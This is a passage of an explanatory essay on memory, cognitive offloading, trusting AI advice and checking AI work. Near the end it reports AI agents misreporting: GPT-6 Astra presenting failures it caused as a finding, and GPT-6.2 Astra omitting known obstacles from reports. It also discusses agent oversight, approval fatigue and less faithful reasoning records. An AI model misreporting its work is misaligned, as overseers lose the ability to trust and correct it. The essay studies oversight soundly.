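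The failed replications that many accounts attribute to the Google effect were of a different experiment, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Volunteers answered trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. People are slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their mind, and after hard questions they were slower with words like "Google". When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this in 2018, they found no significant effect in the first round of data or in both rounds combined, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* notes that Camerer's team could not reach the original researchers to check the details.

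Sparrow then objected that the replication team had shown the same words repeatedly and had made it easier to remember a six-digit number while naming colours, because people received a new number before each block of words instead of before each word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, corrected both points, replaced outdated words such as "Netscape", and analysed data from 89 people. The effect still didn't appear, and the results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

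The result about memory has held up better. In two later experiments, people again forgot more of what they had saved, but only after a practice round had shown them that the computer kept its files. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the effect disappeared. A theory of shared memory would predict this, since people don't rely on a partner who forgets. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* reports a related finding, that people put effort into studying when they expect to have nothing to consult during the test.

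Offloading also frees people to learn other things. After saving one file, volunteers remembered the contents of the next file better. However, *Digital amnesia*, a 2026 study of screenshots, notes that such benefits may be brief.

Reviews of the wider literature are less informative than they look. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. But the comparisons mix memory tests with measures of brain activity and of people's confidence in their own thinking, so the average doesn't show how much people forget. Gong and Yang also write that people who already know a lot are less affected. That would matter a good deal here, but they didn't test the influence of prior knowledge. An earlier review, *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017), judged the evidence that mobile devices affect memory and knowledge limited.

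In the original experiments, people who expected to find a fact again lost roughly one piece of trivia in ten, which they had sensibly chosen not to store. The studies don't show that their ability to remember had weakened. But the same choice becomes a problem when people make it about facts they will need for thinking.

### The case for memory

Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Memory Paradox* that people often remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself, and that schools have encouraged this. They distinguish a pointer, such as remembering that an AI can explain photosynthesis, from a *schema*, the organised body of knowledge, much like a mental model, that lets a student explain it. Someone with only pointers has nothing to reason with until they look something up, and may mistake easy access for understanding.

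Oakley and colleagues' claims about how people learn rest on solid evidence. People remember material better if they practise recalling it than if they reread it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders did slightly better. After a week, those who had practised recall remembered 56% of the passage and the rereaders 42%. Many studies have also found that people remember material for longer if they spread their practice over days or weeks than if they do the same amount in one sitting. Someone who looks up an answer each time doesn't practise recalling it, and the trials of AI in learning that Oakley and colleagues cite are consistent with this evidence.

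They also argue that people need stored knowledge to notice mistakes. If someone multiplies 5 by 10 on a calculator and sees 500, they will be surprised only if they expected 50. A nurse who never learned the multiplication tables could mistype a number and give ten times the right dose without suspecting anything. The example is hypothetical, but Mark LaCour and colleagues tested something similar in 2019 with an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. Very few of the students who used it became suspicious of small errors. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to suspect the calculator, though they were no less likely to use it.

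Other parts of the chapter are more speculative. It recommends that students practise at a level where they get about 85% of answers right, a figure from a mathematical analysis of algorithms learning to sort things into two categories. The analysis doesn't establish that this is reasonable advice for a classroom, though it may be. The chapter also discusses brain circuits at length, but its practical advice hardly depends on them.

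### What calculators did to arithmetic

Schools have already had a long argument about one machine that does the student's work, the calculator. Cheap calculators arrived in the 1970s, and researchers have studied their effects for longer than those of any later device.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 analysis of 79 studies found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became slightly better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic and at solving problems. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where regular calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found that calculators improved students' skills when teachers used them in both lessons and tests. When students took tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not harmed their skills.

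Oakley and colleagues fear that students who depend on calculators never develop a feel for numbers. The meta-analyses are evidence against the strongest version of this worry. But they don't show that children don't need to learn arithmetic, because the students in these studies were still having arithmetic lessons.

An experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz (2008) helps explain why the fourth grade might differ. Third graders spent one class period on multiplication problems, either working out the answers or reading them from a calculator. Children who knew little multiplication did better on a later test if they had worked out the answers. The more a child already knew, the less the method mattered. It seems sensible to learn the basic facts first and then use the machine freely, which is close to what Oakley and colleagues recommend.

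The calculator is only a partial precedent for AI, because it leaves the student to decide whether to multiply or divide. An AI can read the whole problem and make that decision too, so the student may not practise the part that requires understanding.

The calculator studies also bear on the boldest claim in *The Memory Paradox*, which links falling IQ scores to schools that stopped teaching content and memorisation, combined with a growing reliance on devices. IQ scores rose by about three points per decade for most of the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. They have since fallen in several rich countries, in Norway by as much as seven points per generation. Oakley and colleagues write in their introduction that considerable evidence supports the link, but later they describe it as a correlation in timing and acknowledge that correlation is not causation.

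The timing of the Norwegian decline also fits poorly with search engines as the cause. The decline began with people born after the mid-1970s. Someone born in 1976 turned 20 two years before Google was founded, so Google cannot have started it. Calculators arrived early enough, but the meta-analyses found little sign that they harmed even arithmetic. A change in teaching remains possible. Oakley and colleagues point out that younger siblings score lower than older ones, which makes a genetic explanation unlikely but doesn't rule out any other change in children's lives, from what they read to how seriously they take the test.

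They also cite French results in which scores fell most for vocabulary, comprehension and general information. Corentin Gonthier and colleagues reanalysed these results in 2021 and found a decline only in the parts of the test that depend on cultural knowledge. About a quarter of the questions in those parts had become harder for people of the same ability because the culture had changed. The French adults knew fewer of the facts that test designers had chosen in the 1990s, but they may have offloaded those facts or learned different ones. Their scores on the other parts held steady, so this is poor evidence that offloading has made anyone less intelligent.

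### When is a fact worth memorising?

A person can decide whether to memorise a fact by weighing its value against the time needed to learn and review it. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the physicist Michael Nielsen both use flashcard software that shows each card again shortly before they are likely to forget it. The gaps between reviews grow from days to years, so each card takes little time in total. Branwen estimates about five minutes per fact, and his rule is to memorise a fact if he would otherwise lose more than five minutes over his lifetime by looking it up or not knowing it. Nielsen estimated in 2018 that a card takes four to seven minutes over 20 years, and he memorises a fact if doing so seems worth ten minutes of his future time.

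Suppose learning a fact for life takes *L* seconds and asking an AI takes *s* seconds each time. Counting only the time saved on look-ups, the fact is worth learning if a person will need it more than *L*/*s* times. If learning takes five minutes and asking takes 20 seconds, the break-even point is 300/20 = 15 uses. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the break-even point rises to 150.

Branwen's rule includes the cost of not knowing, and this becomes the larger part once look-ups are fast. A person who hasn't learned a fact will sometimes fail to notice that it was needed, and then they won't ask. Let *m* be the share of occasions on which this happens, and *c* the cost of each miss. Assume for simplicity that a person who has memorised the fact always notices. The break-even number of occasions is then

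*n* = *L* / ((1 − *m*)*s* + *mc*)

The table shows the result, rounded up, if learning takes five minutes and each miss costs ten minutes of extra work.

| Time to ask the AI | Never misses the need | Misses it 1% of the time | Misses it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 150 | 38 | 5 |

In the last column, making the AI ten times faster hardly changes the answer, because the extra speed saves time only for people who ask.

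A tool can reduce the misses if it offers help unprompted, as AI Consult does in Penda's clinics. Ordinary reminders can also reduce them, for needs that somebody foresaw. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, though setting one for every routine task would take too long.

When mistakes are serious, even facts that are very rarely needed are worth learning under the rule. Suppose that missing a warning sign does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work, and that a person who hasn't learned the sign would miss it one time in ten. The expected loss is then about ten hours each time the sign appears. If there is only a 1% chance that it will ever appear, the expected loss is still about six minutes, so it is worth spending five minutes to learn the sign.

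A weakness of the rule is that it measures the value of one fact at a time. A single connection on the control panel would have been useless without the others, and the ecology students seem to have needed many facts before each additional one helped much. It often makes more sense to value a whole set of facts together, such as the parts of a device or the basic vocabulary of a subject. New facts also become easier to learn as a person learns related ones, so five minutes is probably too high for an expert and too low for a beginner.

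People don't naturally follow a rule like this. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) summarises experiments in which offloading usually improved immediate performance, but people offloaded more than they needed to, and did so more if the experimenters had allowed it before. Lower ability and lower confidence may also make people more inclined to offload. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) describes how using an outside store weakens people's own memory of what they put there. This gives them a reason to use the store again.

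For Njeri, the rule separates facts that seem equally easy to look up. Exact doses can stay in the machine, because she knows she needs one whenever she prescribes a drug. But she should know the normal heart rate of a four-month-old, because nothing prompts her to look it up, and without it she won't notice that a rate on the form is too high. She should also know roughly how large a dose ought to be, since a rough figure is easy to remember and is enough for her to notice a tenfold error.

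## What must people know to direct an AI and decide when to rely on it?

Someone who knows the right facts can notice when she needs to ask an AI something. She must still say what she wants from it, which is hard if she hasn't worked that out herself. Then she has to decide whether to accept the answer, which depends on knowing where the AI tends to fail.

### Goals that people find by doing the work

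How much a person must know to direct an AI seems to depend on how good the AI is, which keeps changing. In *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*, Andy Matuschak (2024) looked for a lasting answer by asking which tasks people could never hand over completely, however capable AI became. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.)

Matuschak had asked GPT-4 to translate an algorithm from the programming language JavaScript into Python. The result contained serious bugs because the two languages handle numbers differently. GPT-4 kept making the same mistake after he explained it, so he had to know both languages well enough to fix the program himself. But he thought this need was temporary. The original program and the languages' documentation contained everything required for a correct translation, and a machine could in principle prove that the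 new program did the same as the old one.

A composer writing a cello concerto may lack the words to describe the sound she wants, but the bigger problem is that she doesn't yet know what she wants. She tries a theme, hears how it fits with the rest, and changes her idea of the piece. An AI could write a concerto from her first description, but it would not be the one she would have reached by composing it herself.

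Matuschak argues that much of engineering, architecture, business and medicine is like this. For example, programmers seldom use the tools that can turn an exact specification into software. He believes this is because people can't say exactly how they want software to behave until they have built it and reacted to it.

To steer such work, a person needs what Matuschak calls *taste*. This includes a stock of ideas and techniques, a sense of what each would do to the work, and the ability to see whether it had that effect. Someone who wants a cute picture for a party invitation doesn't need taste, because almost any cute picture will do. But a professional artist can't get the image she wants by telling the AI only whether she likes each attempt, because there are too many possible images.

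Concepts help people build this stock of ideas. A cook may know several recipes for braised dishes without seeing what they have in common. If she understands braising as a method, and her AI cookbook suggests steamed fennel on a cold night, she can decide she would rather have it braised.

People can't form some goals without technical knowledge. Matuschak's example is Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank. Its inventor needed to know the problems with earlier digital currencies, which were often technical. If the users of a currency decide by majority vote which payments are valid, one person can create thousands of fake identities and outvote everyone else (a *Sybil attack*). Someone who has never heard of this problem can't set out to design a currency that resists it. A capable AI might well bring it up unasked, but the inventor would still have to understand the possible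 solutions well enough to choose between them. The inventor would also have to decide whether the supply of money should be fixed, which can encourage people to hoard it.

### Two meanings of judgment

Economists have tried to work out which human abilities become more valuable as tools improve. In a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a worker improves a piece of work step by step. At each step she spots something worth improving with probability γ, and the process ends the first time she fails to. If each improvement is worth *M* after subtracting the cost of her effort, the expected value of the whole process is

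*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ)

A worker with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with a γ of 0.9 makes nine. If a new tool doubles *M*, the first worker gains *M* and the second gains 9*M*. Agrawal and colleagues call the ability to spot improvements *opportunity judgment* and find that better tools always make it more valuable. Skill at carrying out the improvements becomes less valuable because the tool replaces some of it. But generative AI can also suggest improvements, which would narrow the gap between the two workers.

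They define *payoff judgment* as the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, as when a physician picks a treatment for a diagnosed disease. This ability usually becomes more valuable too, unless the tool leads people to cut their own effort too much.

Economists generally use "judgment" to mean knowing what to want. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from being able to tell whether a piece of work is good. They expect people who rely on AI to get worse at judging work if they don't practice, but see no obvious reason why they would get worse at knowing what to want.

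The Bitcoin example suggests a reason. If people need technical knowledge to form some goals, those who never acquire it will have fewer goals to choose from. Matuschak worries that people whose AI solves every problem from start to finish may never see enough of the work to develop taste. He still expects them to keep learning some things, for instance because they enjoy playing the cello or want a say in the technology they depend on.

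### Could an AI learn what someone wants?

Matuschak considered the objection that a sufficiently capable AI might learn a person's taste and then produce what she would have chosen. He thought whether it could would depend on how personal the goal was. A diagnosis is fairly objective, so an AI should in principle be able to reach the same one as a doctor. But if a composer wants her concerto to capture her inner life, the AI might have to simulate her experience. He put architecture somewhere in between.

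AI has since become good at imitating an established style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked expert writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing which ones AI had written. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages. But after the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, these readers picked its passage as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and as better written about 58% of the time.

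*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many writers were shaken to discover that they preferred the AI's text, and began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. The experiment leaves some room for this view, because both the humans and the AI had detailed instructions about what each passage should contain, so neither had to decide what to write about.

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested whether an AI could learn an ordinary person's taste. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and an AI interviewed them about their preferences. The system used the interview and most of the ratings to predict the other 45, with an average error of about 0.55 points. Other participants who studied the same material made larger errors. When people rated the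 photographs again later, their new ratings were further from their original ones than the AI's predictions were.

This last result doesn't mean that the AI knew people's taste better than they did, because a person's rating of a photograph varies from day to day. A repeat rating adds a second day's variation to the first, while a prediction adds none. The interviews and the language model also contributed little, reducing the error by 2.3% compared with an older kind of image model trained on the same person's ratings.

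Attempts to predict a wider range of answers have had less success. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI copies of individuals built from detailed data about each person. The copies had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, but were not significantly better than copies built from demographic details alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that in many tests, models' predictions of people's answers to a personality questionnaire still stayed close to the typical person's answers.

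People may also have trouble describing preferences they already have. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. An AI given a record of someone's choices predicted 74% of their later ones, while an AI given the written instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were as informative as the instructions. Most of the difference came from how people wrote, since instructions drafted by an AI did about as well as the record of choices. When people had to pick which of the two AIs should act for them, they were about as likely to choose the more accurate one as if they had guessed.

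A person's past choices between lotteries are a good guide to their next choice because each new lottery resembles the last. But in creative work, a person's goals can change from one draft to the next. A designer who rejects a colour may dislike it in general or only on this page. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) warns that an AI that treats every comment as permanent will draw the wrong conclusions. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026) describes a similar problem in video production, where AI may reinterpret a creator's idea at each stage until the result no longer matches it.

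An AI can often learn a preference that somebody has already acted on, but it has much less to go on when the person is still forming the preference. It may still be useful then. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people work out what they would choose if they carefully considered all the available information.

### Knowing when the machine is wrong

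The simplest thing to know about an AI is how often it is right, but knowing which cases it gets wrong is more useful, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a clinical officer and an AI each decide whether 100 children need to see a specialist. The answer is yes or no, so when they disagree, exactly one is right. In 80 ordinary cases, the notes contain everything that matters, and the AI is right 95% of the time. In the other 20, the officer can notice something hard to put into notes, such as how ill the child looks, and the AI is right only 40% of the time. The officer is right 75% of the time in both groups. Assume that within each group, the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the officer is wrong.

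| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the officer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary cases | 57 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 cases with incomplete notes | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| All 100 cases | 63 | 21 | 12 | 4 |

They disagree about 33 children. If the officer always trusts herself, she gets 63 + 12 = 75 cases right. If she knows only that the AI is right 84% of the time overall, she should always follow it, and she gets 63 + 21 = 84 right. But if she knows that the AI does badly when the notes are incomplete, she can follow it in the ordinary cases and trust herself in the others, and she gets 63 + 19 + 9 = 91 right.

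Knowing the AI's average accuracy is therefore worth nine correct decisions, and knowing when it fails is worth 16. A more precise average would be worth nothing, because she would follow the AI whether it was right 80% or 90% of the time, as both beat her own 75%.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used an imaginary assembly line to study how people learn where an AI fails. Paid participants had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned them four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost them 16. They could instead have a computer work out the answer, which was always right but earned them nothing. At these rates, advice is worth accepting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

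The volunteers learned by trial and error which objects Marvin got wrong. One first concluded that it failed on small red circles. Then it got small blue ones wrong too, and she didn't work out until about halfway through the task that it failed on all small circles. People did better when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule than when they followed a complicated one, even if its accuracy was the same. They could also cope if Marvin was sometimes right about the objects it usually got wrong. But when it made occasional mistakes on other objects too, they hardly improved with practice, and only about half of them made the best choice. This is discouraging for people who use language models, because the models' mistakes seldom follow a simple rule.

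What people learn about an AI can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team worse if the new version fails on different cases. Suppose a new version of the AI in the example can see and hear the children. It gets 18 of the 20 difficult cases right but does slightly worse on the ordinary ones, getting 70 of 80 right. Its overall accuracy rises from 84% to 88%, but if the officer keeps to her old rule, she now gets 70 + 15 = 85 cases right instead of 91.

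### Misplaced confidence

People who have only an AI's own words to go on have difficulty judging how likely its answers are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models of 2023 and 2024, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy.

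Users don't normally see the probability that a language model assigns to each possible answer, but these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

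Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal probability, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", people's trust became more accurate. But they did not answer more questions correctly, because most of them didn't know the subjects. Across the experiments, people who overruled the AI were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing when the AI fails helps the clinical officer only because she has her own knowledge to use instead.

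People can also overestimate that knowledge. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to search the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and asked others to answer without it. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather, without help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had returned nothing useful, so they can't simply have learned more. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to knowledge for their own knowledge. These experiments used search engines, and a chatbot that explains everything fluently might make the illusion stronger.

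People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Such mistakes lead people to divide work badly. *Knowing What You Handed Over* (Cowell, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which people and an AI shared a classification task. Together they did better than the AI alone, but only when the AI decided which items to pass to the person. When people decided, the gain disappeared because they couldn't tell which items they would get wrong themselves. Cowell thinks people can learn to do this better, and suggests asking students to defend how they split a task with an AI.

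Letting the AI decide when to call on a person looks like a good solution when the AI has all the relevant information. It wouldn't work well for the 20 children in the example, because the AI can't tell from the notes that something is missing.

### When people and AI do better together

A person who can't tell when the AI is wrong may make the results worse by getting involved. If the officer in the example tossed a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed, she would get about 80 cases right, more than the 75 she would get alone but fewer than the AI's 84.

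Experiments have produced the same pattern. A 2024 analysis pooled 106 of them, mostly with AI systems that were not language models. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. It also tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on creative ones. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

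In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then used AI agents to gather 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably well behind those of late 2026.

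Teams did relatively well when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not explain the result.

Even experts can fail to benefit from an AI's advice. In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, sometimes with the patient's history and sometimes with an AI's predictions. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. A misleading shadow can fool both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that unless radiologists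 can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

Radiologists can also trust an AI too much. Margondai and colleagues cite another experiment from 2023, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy fell too.

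*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people were often happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Keeping this control works best when the decision depends on what they want. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and forgets to rule out an extremely long layover. If she has to approve the booking, she will see the layover and refuse. But she can't tell from the booking whether the AI missed a cheaper flight.

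## What must people know to check an AI's work?

The traveller could spot a long layover at a glance, but she would have to repeat the AI's search to rule out a cheaper flight. How much a checker has to know depends largely on whether checking is much easier than doing the work or almost as hard.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but someone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with a single multiplication. Similarly, a school timetable may take days to draw up, but anyone can check whether it puts two classes in the same room at the same time.

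Omissions are harder to check for. If an AI summarises a 200-page contract on one page, a lawyer can quickly look up the clause behind each sentence, but she can't be sure the summary includes everything important unless she reads the contract or already knows it well.

Let *D* be the time a person needs to do a task herself, *C* the time she needs to check the AI's version, and *p* the share of cases in which the AI's version fails and she has to do the work after all. If the AI's own time costs nothing, using it saves time when *C* + *pD* is less than *D*, or

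*C* < (1 − *p*)*D*

If a task takes a person an hour and the AI fails one time in five, using the AI saves time only if checking its work takes less than 48 minutes. This limit assumes that the check finds every failure. A quick check that misses half of them seems to save more time, until the missed errors cause trouble.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has some of the easiest and most reliable checks. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Even if an AI writes thousands of lines that no human reads, the kernel will reject the proof if a single step fails. Several of the AI proofs of 2026 were written in Lean.

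The kernel cannot check whether a theorem written in Lean means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone writes the theorem in Lean and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could refute it in one line, and the kernel would accept the refutation.

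Nobody would fall for this, because the theorem is famous, but the difference is easier to miss with an obscure problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about writing large numbers as sums of powers. The version it proved allowed 1 as one of the powers. Erdős and his co-authors had also asked a harder question that excluded 1, and that one was still open. Aristotle's proof was correct, but people who knew the problem's history had to explain which question it had answered.

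Programmers can also prove things about software, and they have the same difficulty. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and asks an AI to prove that the program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification. The specification also has to require that the returned list contain exactly the same numbers as the original.

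A person who relies on a proof checker such as Lean has to read the statement being proved and any new definitions it uses. She also has to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and Lean can list the assumptions for her. This may mean reading a page instead of a book, but she needs to understand the subject well enough to notice a missing condition.

No program can check a diagnosis the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. A later test may confirm the diagnosis, but sometimes there is no later test, and recovery doesn't settle the question, because a patient with a mild infection may recover after the wrong treatment. Research plans are even harder to check, because the only sure way to find out whether a plan works is to carry it out. Even then, nobody learns what the rejected plans would have found. In such cases people have to rely on a reviewer's judgment, which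 is sometimes wrong.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A reviewer can miss errors or flag sound work. Her *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs she flags. Suppose she reviews 1,000 outputs with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table compares an AI that is wrong 2% of the time with one that is wrong 0.2% of the time. The last row assumes each flag takes ten minutes to investigate.

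| | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.2% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 2 |
| Errors she catches | 15 | 1.5 |
| Sound outputs she flags | 49 | about 50 |
| Share of her flags that are real errors | 15 of 64, or 23% | about 3% |
| Errors she misses | 5 | 0.5 |
| Time spent on flags per error caught | 43 minutes | 5 hours 43 minutes |

She judges about 95% of the outputs correctly in both cases, yet most of her flags are false alarms. With the better AI, one in 34 of her flags is a real error. She might naturally conclude that the work is nearly always fine and check it less carefully.

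Experiments on visual search suggest that she would also miss more of the errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, a task like screening luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If the reviewer's detection rate fell from 75% to 50% with the better AI, she would miss one error per 1,000 outputs instead of five, so people would still be better off using that AI. But they may give it more work because it is more reliable. With ten times as many outputs, she would miss ten errors.

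A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, she has to get better at telling bad work from good. She needs three things to do that: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of what the system has been doing, and a standard that doesn't come from the system.

### Knowing the subject

A little knowledge can make a hard check easy, as this invented example shows. An AI plans a day's work for a bakery that has 40 tins and 60 scoops of flour. Every loaf needs a tin. A large loaf takes two scoops of flour and earns €3, and a small one takes one scoop and earns €2. The AI recommends 20 loaves of each size, which would earn €100.

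Anyone can check that this plan uses 40 tins and 60 scoops. Seeing whether another plan would earn more is harder. The baker could try other combinations but might never be sure she had tried enough. Someone who has studied this kind of problem would price each tin and each scoop at €1. A large loaf then uses €3 worth of tins and flour, and a small one uses €2 worth, which is what each loaf earns. Since the whole stock is worth €100, no plan can earn more than that.

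A problem of this type was the hardest of four in a study of how people solve problems with AI. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Accuracy was 95.2% on a problem about percentages, 81.0% on one about a right-angled triangle, 66.7% on one about probability, and 47.8% on the one like the bakery problem. On that last problem, the share of people who thought their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer people said they could prove their answer.

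These results are only weak evidence that people cannot check work they don't understand. The study didn't measure how much mathematics participants knew and had no comparison group without AI. Only about 48% of participants reported using AI for complex problems, compared with 74% for merely difficult ones, so some of the wrong answers were probably their own. Better evidence comes from a study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which volunteers did worse when they overruled an AI on subjects they mostly didn't know.

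Experts also risk overestimating how well they can check an AI's work when they move slightly outside their field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced programmer who uses AI to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Because she knows what good code looks like in general, she may feel more qualified to check this code than she is.

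### Knowing what the system has done

An AI *agent* takes a series of actions by itself, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Its final report may look fine even if something went wrong along the way.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models samples of its own work. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusions might have believed it, but anyone who compared the settings with the failed runs could have found the real cause.

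Psychologists use the term *situation awareness* for a person's understanding of what is happening in the system she is responsible for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents need it while the agent is working, because an agent can delete a file or make a payment before anyone reads the final report. An early mistake can also spread, since every later step may build on a misread search result.

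But agents produce plans, reasoning and tool requests faster than anyone can read them, and many repeatedly ask for permission. Users start to click "approve" without reading, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

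A person can lose track of what an agent is doing even if the agent seldom makes a mistake. She has nothing to do for long stretches, and then has to understand a complicated situation quickly and take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if tired overseers approve bad work and developers use those approvals to train the next model, that model may learn to produce more bad work.

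The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that developers build in pauses at important decisions and design screens that help people catch up with what an agent has done. It also recommends that employers rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue. The paper draws on users' own reports, early studies of programmers and research about older kinds of automation. It makes a good case that overseeing agents is hard, but there is less evidence that its remedies would work.

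People can also reduce how much situation awareness they need. Nobody has to watch an AI look for a proof, because a proof assistant's kernel can check the result however the AI found it. A company can have an agent work on a copy of its files and inspect the changes before accepting them. Situation awareness matters most when actions are hard to undo or when there is no good test of the result.

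Another approach is to have a second AI watch the first and alert a person when something looks wrong. The person would then have much less to read. But the second AI will miss some problems and raise some false alarms, and if real problems are rare, most of its alerts will be false. The person would still need to understand enough of what the first AI was doing to tell which alerts were real.

To catch up on an agent's work, people depend on records, including the agent's own account. Developers publish a *system card* with the results of their tests on a new model. According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. Many models also write out their reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder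 to monitor*, that this reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

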